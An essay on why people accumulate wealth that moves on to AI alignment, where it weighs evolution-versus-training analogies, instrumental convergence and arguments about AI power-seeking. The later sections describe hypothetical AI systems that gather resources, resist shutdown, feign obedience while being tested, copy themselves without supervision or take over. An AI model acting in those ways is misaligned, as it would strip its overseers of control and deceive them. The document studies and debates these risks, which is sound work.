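In the simplest economic model of saving, people save while they work and spend the money after they retire. The economist Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000) that this model can't explain how much the richest households save, even if they also want to provide for their heirs. He concluded that they must either regard wealth as an end in itself or get something from holding it, such as power or status.

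A simple version of his model shows how this works. Suppose a woman has a certain amount to divide between what she will spend in her life, C, and wealth that she will never spend, w, both in millions of dollars. Suppose also that her satisfaction is

−1/C + log(w + 100)

An extra million of spending is worth about 1/C² to her, and an extra million of wealth is worth about 1/(w + 100). If she has $10 million or less, she spends everything because spending is worth more. If she has $320 million, she does best to spend $20 million and keep $300 million, because an extra million of either is then worth about 1/400. She has 32 times as much money as someone with $10 million but spends only twice as much, because her desire for consumption is nearly satisfied while her desire for wealth weakens much more slowly.

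Everyone could have the same desire, because people with less than $10 million would behave exactly as if they lacked it. This weakens any inference from ordinary workers or lottery winners that people want money only for its uses. But the formula also doesn't explain why she wants the $300 million. She might enjoy the total itself, the influence it gives her over politicians, or the thought of the hospital that will one day have her name on it. Wealth is her final goal only in the first case.

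Old people often have simpler reasons to keep their savings. In *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Bailey Jones found that medical costs for retired single Americans rise quickly with age, particularly for those with higher incomes. They also found that the risk of living long and needing expensive care explains much of the saving by better-off retirees. People who do this precautionary saving can leave large estates without intending to.

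Later work attributes more of retirees' saving to bequests. In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?* (2021), the same economists and Rory McGee found that medical costs are an important reason for saving among middle-income singles, while the wish to leave money to others is important among couples and high-income singles. Neither reason requires anyone to want wealth for its own sake. But medical costs can't explain a very large fortune. If the founder expected to pay $400,000 a year for 25 years of nursing, she would need $10 million, a fifth of what she has.

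A fortune can also grow without its owner doing much about it or wanting more. In Keynes's example, British investments abroad earned about 6½ per cent a year, and investors spent half of this and left the rest to accumulate. He calculated that £40,000 of the treasure Francis Drake brought home in 1580 would have grown to £4 billion by 1930 at the remaining 3¼ per cent. If the founder earned 6½ per cent on her $50 million and spent half the return, she would spend more than $1.6 million in the first year and still have about $180 million after forty years.

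In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (2019), Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm and colleagues used Norwegian tax records to compare how much households saved. Richer households did not save a much larger share of their income, leaving out rises in the value of what they already owned. They got richer mostly because they kept shares and businesses that had gone up in value. Some may have kept them because they loved their growing wealth, and others because they never thought of a reason to sell.

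A growing fortune is weak evidence that its owner wants wealth unless the owner gives something up for it. An heir's fortune can grow while he leaves his shares alone. A founder gives up time and risks her savings, but she may do so for the work or the respect it brings.

### How a few people can account for most of the total

Most people seem to have a limit, in that they would be content with a finite sum or would work less as they got richer. Few ever reach it. A woman who wants $10 million and earns $50,000 a year will behave for her whole life much like someone who wants $100 billion. Her limit would affect her behavior only if she suddenly became rich.

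People without a limit have a disproportionate effect on the total amount wanted. Suppose that 23 people in a hundred ask for $100 billion each and the other 77 ask for $10 million each. The 77 want $770 million in total, while the 23 want $2.3 trillion, which is more than 99.9 per cent of what the hundred want. If only one person in the hundred asked for $100 billion, that person would still account for about 99 per cent of the total. The average is more than $1 billion per person in both cases, although 99 of the hundred people in the second case want only $10 million.

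Most people who want $100 billion will never get it, but some people do become very rich. Bath Spa University notes that the richest person's fortune of over $200 billion would have paid for more than 200,000 ideal lives at $1 million each. At $10 million each, it would still have paid for 20,000.

Looking only at the largest fortunes gives a misleading picture of what people in general want, because it leaves out founders who stopped at $10 million.

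Keynes expected that some people would still pursue wealth blindly after everyone else had enough, but that the rest of us would no longer have to applaud them. Ignoring them may be harder than he thought, because the competition Marx described can force even contented business owners to keep expanding.

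## Wealth, reproduction and the comparison of evolution with AI training

If natural selection produced the motives that keep the founder making money, those motives must once have helped people leave descendants, but they may no longer do so. Her second company takes most of her waking hours, and people don't start companies in order to have more children. Some alignment theorists see this gap between what selection favored and what people want as a warning about AI. The size of the gap partly determines how serious the warning is.

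### Status and children in 33 societies

The best evidence about the past comes from societies without industry or widespread contraception. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. These studies measured a man's status by his strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and his reproductive success by measures such as how many wives, births and surviving children he had.

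The overall correlation was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31), so men one standard deviation higher in status were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in reproductive success. If the standard deviation were three surviving children, the difference would be a little more than half a child. Among other primates, the link between a male's rank and his mating success is much stronger. The paper reports it as 0.80 on a transformed scale, which is a correlation of about 0.66.

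Status apparently mattered no less among foragers, many of whom have customs that prevent anyone from getting rich. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for horticulturalists, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Wealth was no better or worse than strength or hunting skill at predicting how many children a man had. This suggests that selection for seeking status did not begin with farming, and that wealth was only one of several things that brought a man more children.

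These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a man with many grown sons may gain status because of them. Foragers today may also differ from those of the distant past. The analysis covers only men, so it provides little evidence about why the founder would want status.

### Rich men in Britain

In modern Britain, richer men still have more children. *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (Nettle and Pollet, 2008) used a survey that followed people born in Britain in one week of March 1958 until they were 46. By that age, men have had about 96 per cent of their children, according to *Male income and reproductive success*, Collins's summary of the article.

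The difference arose because more of the poorer men had no children. Suppose 30 out of 100 poor men are childless, compared with 15 out of 100 rich men, and all the others have two children each. The poor men then average 1.4 children and the rich men 1.7, although rich fathers have no more children than poor fathers. If this is how money helps, a man who already earns enough to find a partner and start a family is unlikely to have many more children by earning another million.

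Women with higher personal incomes had fewer children. Income may not be the cause, because mothers often earn less after taking time away from work. But the correlation makes it less plausible that the founder's ambition still increases her fitness.

Nettle and Pollet also compared Britain with seven other societies. The link between men's wealth and how many children they had was weakest in industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies where many men had several wives. So the link has weakened, but even in industrial countries it was at least as strong as the links biologists have found between other traits and number of offspring in wild animals.

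### Small families in Sweden

Counting children may be misleading if rich parents have few children but many great-grandchildren. Rogers's model of inherited wealth allows for this, because heirs who each receive more land can raise more children of their own. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested the idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012). They studied 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and traced their descendants until the end of 2009.

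They estimated each person's long-term fitness by working out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, multiplying that by how closely the descendant was related to the person, and adding up the results. A grandchild shares a quarter of the person's genes, so a grandchild who could expect 1.8 more children added 0.45 to the total.

The table shows how people from different families compared, in standard deviations. The figures for university are converted from odds.

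| Comparison | School marks | Entering university | Family income | Long-term fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents had one or two children, not seven or more | 0.33 higher | 0.96 higher | 0.21 higher | 0.12 lower |
| Parents had high-status jobs, not unskilled manual ones | 0.41 higher | 1.41 higher | 0.77 higher | 0.10 higher |

People from small families did better at school and earned more, but they had slightly lower long-term fitness. Their parents had fewer descendants, both because they had fewer children and because each child left slightly fewer descendants. The social advantages of a small family lasted as far as the parents' great-grandchildren and were largest where the parents already had high status. Long-term fitness rose with the number of children a person had, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families, yet the average person in the study had only 1.7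 children.

Goodman and colleagues' estimates show a small lasting reproductive benefit from high status (last column of the table), although they conclude that there was none. The benefit came mostly from the first generation, in which poor men were more often childless. The grandchildren of high-status parents had no more children than other people, and the great-grandchildren had fewer by 2009, mostly because their families had children later.

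Sweden has a generous welfare state, so almost every child survives whatever the parents own. In a harsher country, or in a disaster that only rich families survived, inherited wealth might still lead to more descendants. But over the roughly ninety years that Goodman and colleagues could observe, parents who had fewer children raised their families' status but ended up with fewer descendants.

More recent genetic data point in a similar direction. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 409,629 British people using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. People whose scores predicted higher earnings tended to have fewer children. The pattern reversed among people who became parents late. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with two effects that economists also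 use to explain working hours. Someone who can earn more can afford more children, but also loses more pay by taking time off to raise them.

The genetic study's result does not contradict the finding about British men, because income depends on much besides genes and the genetic study included women. Together, the two studies suggest that earning money helps some men become fathers, but that people with the abilities that help them earn it tend to have slightly smaller families today.

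### Why the link weakened

Goodman and colleagues describe the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance these against having children, because wealth and status used to be good predictors of whether children would survive and reproduce. In modern economies, parents can keep spending on their children's education and careers long after their survival is secure. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary explanations, describes this investment as potentially unlimited. The review contrasts Kaplan's theory with the simpler view that contraception has separated sex from reproduction faster than selection could respond.

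Kaplan's theory fits the Swedish evidence well and could also help explain large fortunes. If the founder leaves her money to her grandchildren, the money will probably improve their education more than it increases the number of children they have, though she may still feel that she is doing what a good grandmother should.

Almost nobody uses wealth to have as many descendants as possible. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children. A rich man who wanted only descendants would try to do the same and lose interest in his business. Few rich men do, and most would not be tempted even if someone explained how many more children they could have this way.

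### From evolution to AI training

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of internal numbers so that its behavior earns higher scores. They can observe the behavior, but they do not write the system's motives and cannot easily read them from the numbers.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training with natural selection. Selection favored whatever spread genes, but it left people wanting particular things, such as sweet food and status, and they kept wanting them when their surroundings changed. Training favors whatever raises the score, so it may produce a system that pursues particular things that usually went with high scores, and keeps pursuing them in new surroundings even when its developers would hate the result.

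The comparison with evolution supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which Carlsmith sets out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). They expect current methods to give AI systems a tangle of strange drives. They think the world such a system would most want contains almost nothing that people value, and that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could take over and bring that world about. Human evolution is evidence about where strange drives might come from, but not about whether a machine could take over the world.

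### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI alignment, objects that selection never aimed at fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and the favored trait keeps changing. In England, dark moths became common when soot blackened the cities, because birds found them harder to see. Pale moths became common again when the air became cleaner. Fitness was "increasing" both times, even though the favored color had reversed.

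Sotala also imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets more of them breed. In one generation, the gene variant for paleness rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of all copies of the gene. On average, each copy of this variant has therefore left about 38 per cent more copies than each copy of its rival. But the breeder wanted pale moths, and this figure only measures how strongly he favored them.

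On this view, people still want the things that selection favored, including sex, children and the well-being of those children. Parents limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers usually had small families because children were a burden, and farmers had larger ones because children could work. Modern parents may be weighing the same things as their ancestors in new conditions. Developers, unlike nature, can keep rewarding the same thing throughout training. Sotala therefore thinks the human case is weak evidence that AI systems will keep wanting what developers trained them to want.

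Dynomight replies that selection never favored any of these lesser goals for its own sake. Someone who is very good at making attractive people laugh but never has children will not pass on the genes behind that skill.

Sotala and dynomight disagree more about what to compare with a developer's aim than about people. Sotala is right that natural selection had no plan for people to depart from, and Tooby and Cosmides would agree. But a developer does have an aim, and usually rewards something easier to measure. For example, a company may want its system to give true answers but reward answers that human raters believe. If the raters are sometimes wrong, a system could pursue exactly what the company rewarded and still mislead its users, and training it for longer on the same reward would not help.

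### A motive that carried over well

Eli Tyre drew an optimistic lesson from status in the post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. The sources of status vary widely between societies and over time. Yet people work out what their own society admires and plan for decades to achieve it, in careers their ancestors could not have imagined. They even compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

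Tyre contrasts this with the features heterosexual men find attractive in women, such as smooth skin. These features were signs of health and fertility, but a man who learns that a woman is infertile usually finds her no less attractive. The desire for status does not seem to depend on similar visible signs. So selection can apparently produce an abstract goal in people, who then work out how to reach it.

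One objection is that Tyre's argument may be circular. We call something "status" if people strive for it, so people still strive for status by definition. A commenter noted that grooming is a sign of rank among some primates, but learning this did not make him want to be groomed. If human motives had developed differently, we would have used the word "status" for something else. Another commenter pointed out that people can plan for years without one precise goal, and may have several motives related to status that sometimes conflict.

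Tyre, who had raised the first objection, later called the post badly written. He had believed that selection could not make people want fitness directly, because they had no concept of it, and could only give them desires close to what they see, taste and feel. His narrower claim is that the desire for status suggests this explanation is wrong or incomplete. He does not claim that aligning AI is easy.

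The narrower claim seems right, and it is compatible with the warning. In the 33 societies, men with higher status had somewhat more children. Today the founder can pursue status skillfully for decades without having any more descendants. A motive can carry over well to new surroundings and still lead someone away from the result that selection favored, and better planning can lead them further from it.

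Dynomight tried to separate these two kinds of success by rating how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Status scored 10 out of 10, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average across all seven was 8.2. Dynomight admits to making up the numbers, but sensibly concludes that people have kept most of these goals and that pursuing them no longer leads people to have as many descendants as possible.

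### Who chooses the lessons

Quintin Pope, another critic of the argument, points out that natural selection had very little control over what any person learned. It shaped the brain's reward circuitry, which makes some experiences pleasant and others painful, and people learned from whatever happened to them. Singh and colleagues set up their simulations in the same way, choosing a reward function and then leaving the creature to learn for the rest of its life.

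Suppose the founder felt a rush of pleasure when she sold her first company, and this made her more attached to making deals. Natural selection could not correct that attachment in her, even though it would not bring her more children. At most, selection might slightly change the reward circuitry of later generations. A developer who sees a system earning reward in an unwanted way can change the reward, add new examples and train it again. Pope concludes that developers can control which goals a system learns in ways that have no parallel in evolution.

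There are two answers to this objection. The first is that people's values also differ from what their reward circuitry favors. Many parents would refuse a pill that gave them the pleasures of parenthood without a child. So even if we compare training with a person's lifetime of learning, rather than with evolution, the learner can end up wanting something other than the reward. The second answer is that developers can correct only what they notice. If a system gathers computing power it was not asked for and nobody sees it, the developers have no reason to change the reward.

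Carlsmith adds another difference. Selection could not have given people a motive to pursue fitness itself, because they had no concept of fitness until recently. AI systems first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they probably acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave well. This makes it easier for training to attach motives to those concepts. But a system could understand honesty without caring about it, as a swindler does.

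### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to a different argument from evolution, made by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He expects AI systems themselves to undergo natural selection as companies compete, because systems will vary, some will spread more than others, and new ones will inherit features from old ones. He argues that the most selfish systems will tend to win, as the most selfish living things usually have.

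Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals, in part because breeders often don't let dogs that bite people reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy, change or delete. Competition between companies does not by itself change this, since people still choose which systems to build and buy.

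Control of this kind doesn't guarantee safety, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for being deadly. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever system could realize how people were selecting it and pretend to be obedient. They reply that a system would pretend only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks was trying to prove.

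That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it would not work against Yudkowsky and Soares. On their view, ordinary training could give a system goals its developers did not intend, even without competition between systems. The system might then use deception to protect those goals. Boudry and Friederich set aside the related argument that gaining resources is useful for almost any goal.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing time. Systems that were good at getting resources would then leave more copies, whatever their developers had wanted. Dynomight worries that something similar could happen to ideas. If AI systems exchange messages, instructions to copy themselves to more servers may spread further than instructions to obey. People could then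 lose control of what the systems pass on to one another, even if they control which systems they release.

### One case and no rate

The human case shows that selection for one result can produce minds that want other things, and that these minds may keep wanting those things after learning how the wants arose. But we cannot safely infer from it how often AI training will have the same outcome.

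If a coin lands tails on its first toss, we have some reason to think it is not heavily biased towards heads, but much less reason to think the same of a different coin. Likewise, the outcome of evolution is weaker evidence about AI training than about evolution itself. Training differs from evolution in who chooses the experiences, how quickly mistakes can be corrected and what the learner already understands. Most of these differences favor the developers. But AI systems may face larger changes in their surroundings than people have, and some may become capable of plans that nobody can check. No one knows how to combine these considerations into a probability.

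Whether evolution succeeded with humans also depends on which goal we assume it was training for. People look like a failure if the goal was to have as many descendants as possible, and a success if it was to seek status. To estimate how often training produces the intended goal, researchers would need to train many systems for known goals, place them in new surroundings and find out what they pursue. They can do this with AI systems but could never have done it with our ancestors.

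### When training rewards resources

The comparison is more informative about how a system might come to want resources in particular. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, distinguished three ways AI systems could gain power. They might seek it as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or receive it from people without seeking it. Most of the debate had been about power as a means, but he thought the possibility that AI systems would seek it for its own sake also deserved attention.

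Ngo suggested that a system that was always rewarded for gathering resources during training might adopt the goal of gathering as many as possible. Systems trained by competing with one another might keep trying to outdo their rivals after the competition ended. Suppose developers train a system to run simulated companies, and more money helps in almost every simulation. They might produce a system that seeks money only as a means to other goals, or one that seeks it for its own sake. Both would do well in training, and they would behave differently only when given a task in which extra money was useless.

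Something like this happened with Singh and colleagues' simulated creatures, which did best when thirst felt bad to them even though drinking added nothing to their fitness. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a direct liking for a resource helps most when the learner would otherwise misjudge the resource's value. So developers might expect such a liking in a system that plans badly, and less need for one in a system that already understands what money can do. But a liking that formed early in training, when the system planned badly, might persist later in training. Developers could make such a liking less likely by including many tasks in which gathering too much lowers the score.

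Ngo did not find the small scale of training reassuring. Human motives evolved in small groups, yet some people now want to change the whole world or influence it for centuries. Similarly, a system that learned to want control over a simulated market might later want control over a real one.

He also saw that the human case is hard to interpret, because people have inherited drives towards power and we cannot easily tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Humans came to dominate the planet without a centuries-long plan, mostly because many individuals each tried to extend their own influence a little, for instance by making a slightly better tool.

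### Whether safe AI has to share human motives

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right that AI systems will have strange motives. He also accepts that it would be disastrous to let a superintelligent system reshape the world according to long-term goals that were even slightly wrong. But he denies that developers have to build such a system, and wants them to aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power, whatever else motivates them.

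The founder's bookkeeper is a rough comparison. He may care nothing about medical scanners and have hobbies she finds baffling, but her money is safe as long as he won't steal it when he has the chance. If she instead put him in charge of her fortune and could never dismiss him, every difference between his values and hers would matter.

Carlsmith thinks the bookkeeper's kind of reliability leaves more room for error. Image-recognition programs, for example, sometimes make mistakes no person would, but can still be reliable enough to use. He also complains that people who worry about alignment often count strange behavior by AI systems as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count good behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. When current systems do misbehave, he says, they mostly seem to be pursuing goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task.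 He allows that some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake, the possibility Ngo described.

But the bookkeeper might refuse to steal and still find a legal way to take the money. Carlsmith sees the same danger in an AI system that has long-term goals and looks for ways to achieve them that its scruples don't rule out. A system might also behave well only while it believes people are testing it. And the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do when it first has a real chance to take control. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

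Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him that developers should aim for obedient systems before trying to build perfectly benevolent ones. But they expect attempts at obedience to fail too, because a system whose goals differ even slightly from ours would usually advance its goals further by taking control.

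## From the usefulness of resources to their pursuit by artificial agents

Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for expecting AI systems to seek control doesn't depend on evolution. The founder wanted money for her medical scanner because she could see what the scanner would cost. An artificial agent might want money, energy or computing power for the same kind of reason, even if its training gave it no liking for them.

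Stephen Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 paper. He thought that most highly capable AI systems would try to preserve themselves, keep their present goals and gather resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and named it instrumental convergence. His thesis is that some instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he lists include survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

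### An agent with nobody to impress

Bostrom thinks people acquire more than their bodies need partly for comfort and in large part for social reasons, such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. He suggests that fewer people want resources for altruistic projects or for expensive ones unrelated to their social lives.

Bostrom gives two reasons to reject the inference that a machine without rivals or admirers would stop acquiring resources early. The inference rests on a comparison with people. If the founder were the only person on earth, she might settle for a warm house and a full larder. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent agent that faced no opposition might want only enough computers to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world.

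The first is that resources would have more uses. The founder couldn't do much with a mountain of iron ore, but an agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. It could build faster computers, create simulated civilizations, store backups of itself and strengthen its defenses. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet's worth of resources.

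The second is that resources would become easier to acquire. Once the agent could build a space probe that copied itself from materials it found on the way, it would need only one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to protect the planet and to work out better ways of running it.

Bostrom applies this even to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would help less than the last, but if checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

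### How far the cost has to fall

Suppose success is worth 1,000 to an agent. It is certain to fail without resources, and each unit it gathers halves its chance of failure. The first unit is worth 500, the second 250, and the nth

1,000 / 2ⁿ

The agent should stop when the next unit would cost more than it is worth, just as the woman with ten possible projects should.

| Cost of each unit | Units it gathers | Value of the last unit | Remaining chance of failure |
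|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.95 | 1 in 512 |
| 0.001 | 19 | 0.0019 | 1 in 524,288 |
| Nothing | No limit | Ever closer to nothing | Ever closer to zero |

When the cost falls to a thousandth of what it was, the agent gathers only ten more units. So an agent with this goal behaves very differently when resources cost nothing than when they cost very little. Even nineteen units might be alarming, though, if each were something as large as a power station.

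But Bostrom expects the cost to keep falling as the agent expands. If the first unit costs 100 and each later one costs half as much as the one before, every unit is worth five times its cost. The agent then never stops expanding, although it never spends more than 200 in total. An agent can therefore have a reason to expand forever even if every unit costs something, as long as the cost of another unit falls at least as fast as its value.

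How long an agent keeps acquiring resources also depends on its goal. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, the millionth unit of metal is worth as much to it as the first, so it will never stop acquiring metal if each unit takes the same small effort to get.

Bostrom accepts that the argument doesn't apply in every case. An agent that can't easily gather and use resources may find expansion a waste of effort. Other agents with similar abilities may already have taken everything within reach. An agent that doesn't know whether it has powerful rivals has to consider how they might respond, and Bostrom says we don't yet fully understand what it would do.

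Designers might try to build agents that stop when a result is good enough, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon (1956). In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) doubt that this alone would be safe, because such an agent could meet its target by building a second agent without the same restraint. Similarly, a founder who is content with modest profits can hire an ambitious manager to run the company.

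### Two objections from the human case

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. Suppose such a system runs an electricity grid and, because its goals are slightly wrong, cuts off a town during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but the system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped engineers from taking it off the grid. Carlsmith expects systems that plan in pursuit of the wrong goals to seek power in such ways by default, because power helps with most goals, though he accepts that exceptions are possible.

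One objection is that most people don't seek much power, even though they can plan and they know power is useful. Steven Pinker writes that no law makes intelligent agents become "ruthless conquistadors", and jokes that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect.

Carlsmith replies that people hold back because of their circumstances. They have roughly the same abilities as their neighbors, they have to obey laws, and many ways of gaining power would violate their own moral principles. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but few try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for the effort.

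The check is good evidence that many people would accept great power if it were easy to get, but weaker evidence that they would take as much as they could. In Bain's survey, most people in most countries passed up larger lottery prizes that would have cost them nothing. Some of them might still have taken a billion dollars over nothing. But an agent that expected great power to make things worse for it would not want all it could get.

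The other objection is that people do seek power, but only because of how they evolved. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, and Pinker has made a similar case. Ceglowski blames culture more than evolution. He says that people in Silicon Valley who believe in the dangers of AI seem to be following Bostrom's list of convergent goals as a checklist themselves.

Carlsmith answers that some versions of this objection don't address the argument. Its supporters claim that power is useful and that systems able to plan will notice this, not that AI systems will seek power because people do. The founder would still need money for her scanner even if she lost all interest in status.

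Carlsmith takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Evolution often favored people who sought power, whereas developers can train AI systems not to seek it. A system might then have slightly wrong goals without ever considering a plan to seize anything, much as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith thinks this may be difficult to achieve. People rarely consider murder partly because it would seldom get them what they want, but the system would have to keep ignoring an option that it knew would help.

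Neither objection shows that reasoning doesn't lead to power-seeking. To show that, we would need to find people who don't pursue something even though they know it would help them and could easily get it.

### The bank that Thorstad would not rob

The philosopher David Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

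Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the bank to separate three claims:

- Resources and other kinds of power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue them.
- These agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's definition goes from the first claim to the second in one sentence. Thorstad thinks the second needs an argument of its own, because agents usually have more than one goal and may not sacrifice the others. The third needs an even stronger argument. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

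In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. An agent may have some reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She would have about an even chance of succeeding, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name.

To see how the reasons combine, suppose that keeping her job is worth 40 to her, living abroad with the money is worth 100, and failure is worth −50. She also dislikes lying and stealing, which takes 20 off the value of trying. An attempt is then worth

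½ × 100 + ½ × (−50) − 20 = 5

so she keeps her job. If she were certain to succeed, the theft would be worth 80, and she would steal the money. But if her dislike of lying and stealing took off 70 instead of 20, even a certain success would be worth only 30, and she would stay honest.

Someone certain of success would not fear failure but could still have scruples. Thorstad's scruples rule out robbery, but he would presumably accept the same sum as an honest gift. Carlsmith points out that a system able to take over the world easily and in many ways could probably find a way that its scruples allowed. A slight preference for having the power would then be enough for it to take over. He thinks the older arguments about AI risk were mostly about such a system, and he finds it much less clear what weaker systems would do.

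He adds that the agent must be able to carry out a long plan and must care about results far enough in the future. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of software may not have time to acquire more computers and use them.

Many people defend Thorstad's third claim by arguing that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that most such failures would not be nearly serious enough to threaten humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it need not threaten anyone. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that their loss hardly mattered to it.

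He doubts that systems that understand morality as well as language models do would go so badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But because the question was hypothetical and the model had no way of giving anyone a tumor, its answer is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the opportunity.

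### Why counting goals is not enough

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favor seeking power. Thorstad focuses on a well-known attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues. As a simple example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so there is an 80 per cent chance it would rather stay on.

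Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced shutdown with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent could move between but never leave. It might spend its time there counting sheep. If Dreamland had sixteen states, the same reasoning would give an 80 per cent chance that the agent would choose to count sheep forever. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between the sixteen states, but then counting the outcomes on each side isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

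He also points out that a man who meets an old woman at a crossing could rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him random values. Training doesn't give an AI system random goals either, though they may not be the goals developers want.

This is a strong objection to deriving probabilities from counting, but it doesn't affect the simpler argument that a system usually can't finish its task after it is shut down.

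### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general definition of power. He calls a set of chances for every possible outcome a lottery. If L(A) stands for all the lotteries an agent could bring about from position A, then A gives it at least as much power as B when

L(B) ⊆ L(A)

In other words, the agent can do everything from A that it could do from B. For example, the founder has more power with $50 million than with $40 million if she can leave the extra $10 million in the bank and live as though she didn't have it.

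Tarsney then imagines an agent whose goals are unknown, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that the agent is more likely to choose A than B if A offers everything B does and something more. If A widens the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose A and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. He thinks this supports the claims that survival and free information are convergent goals. It also gives some support to the same claim about money, energy and computing power, if we assume they help with every goal.

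The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, nobody could be worse off for having it. Tarsney replies that his own results also show what agents would risk for power. But he accepts that real choices rarely fit his definition, because most open some possibilities and close others. The founder's second company, for example, lets her build a scanner but takes away her free evenings.

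In such cases, we may be unable to rank the choices by power in a way that predicts what agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one in six each. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

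| What the agent likes | If it can rule one out | If it can favor one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Only one of the four outcomes | 33% | 50% |

The first agent wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while the second wants a better chance of the only outcome it likes. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. People differ in the same way. A man who would be happy with most of the lives he might lead wants insurance, whereas a woman who cares only about ending malaria may prefer a small chance of an enormous fortune.

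According to Thorstad, Gallow has also found that superintelligent agents may be biased towards keeping their options open. But they could have this bias without wanting to make their options as secure as possible. Gallow argues that taking power from people might even close options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. For example, a trader who ruined all her competitors and customers would have nobody left to trade with.

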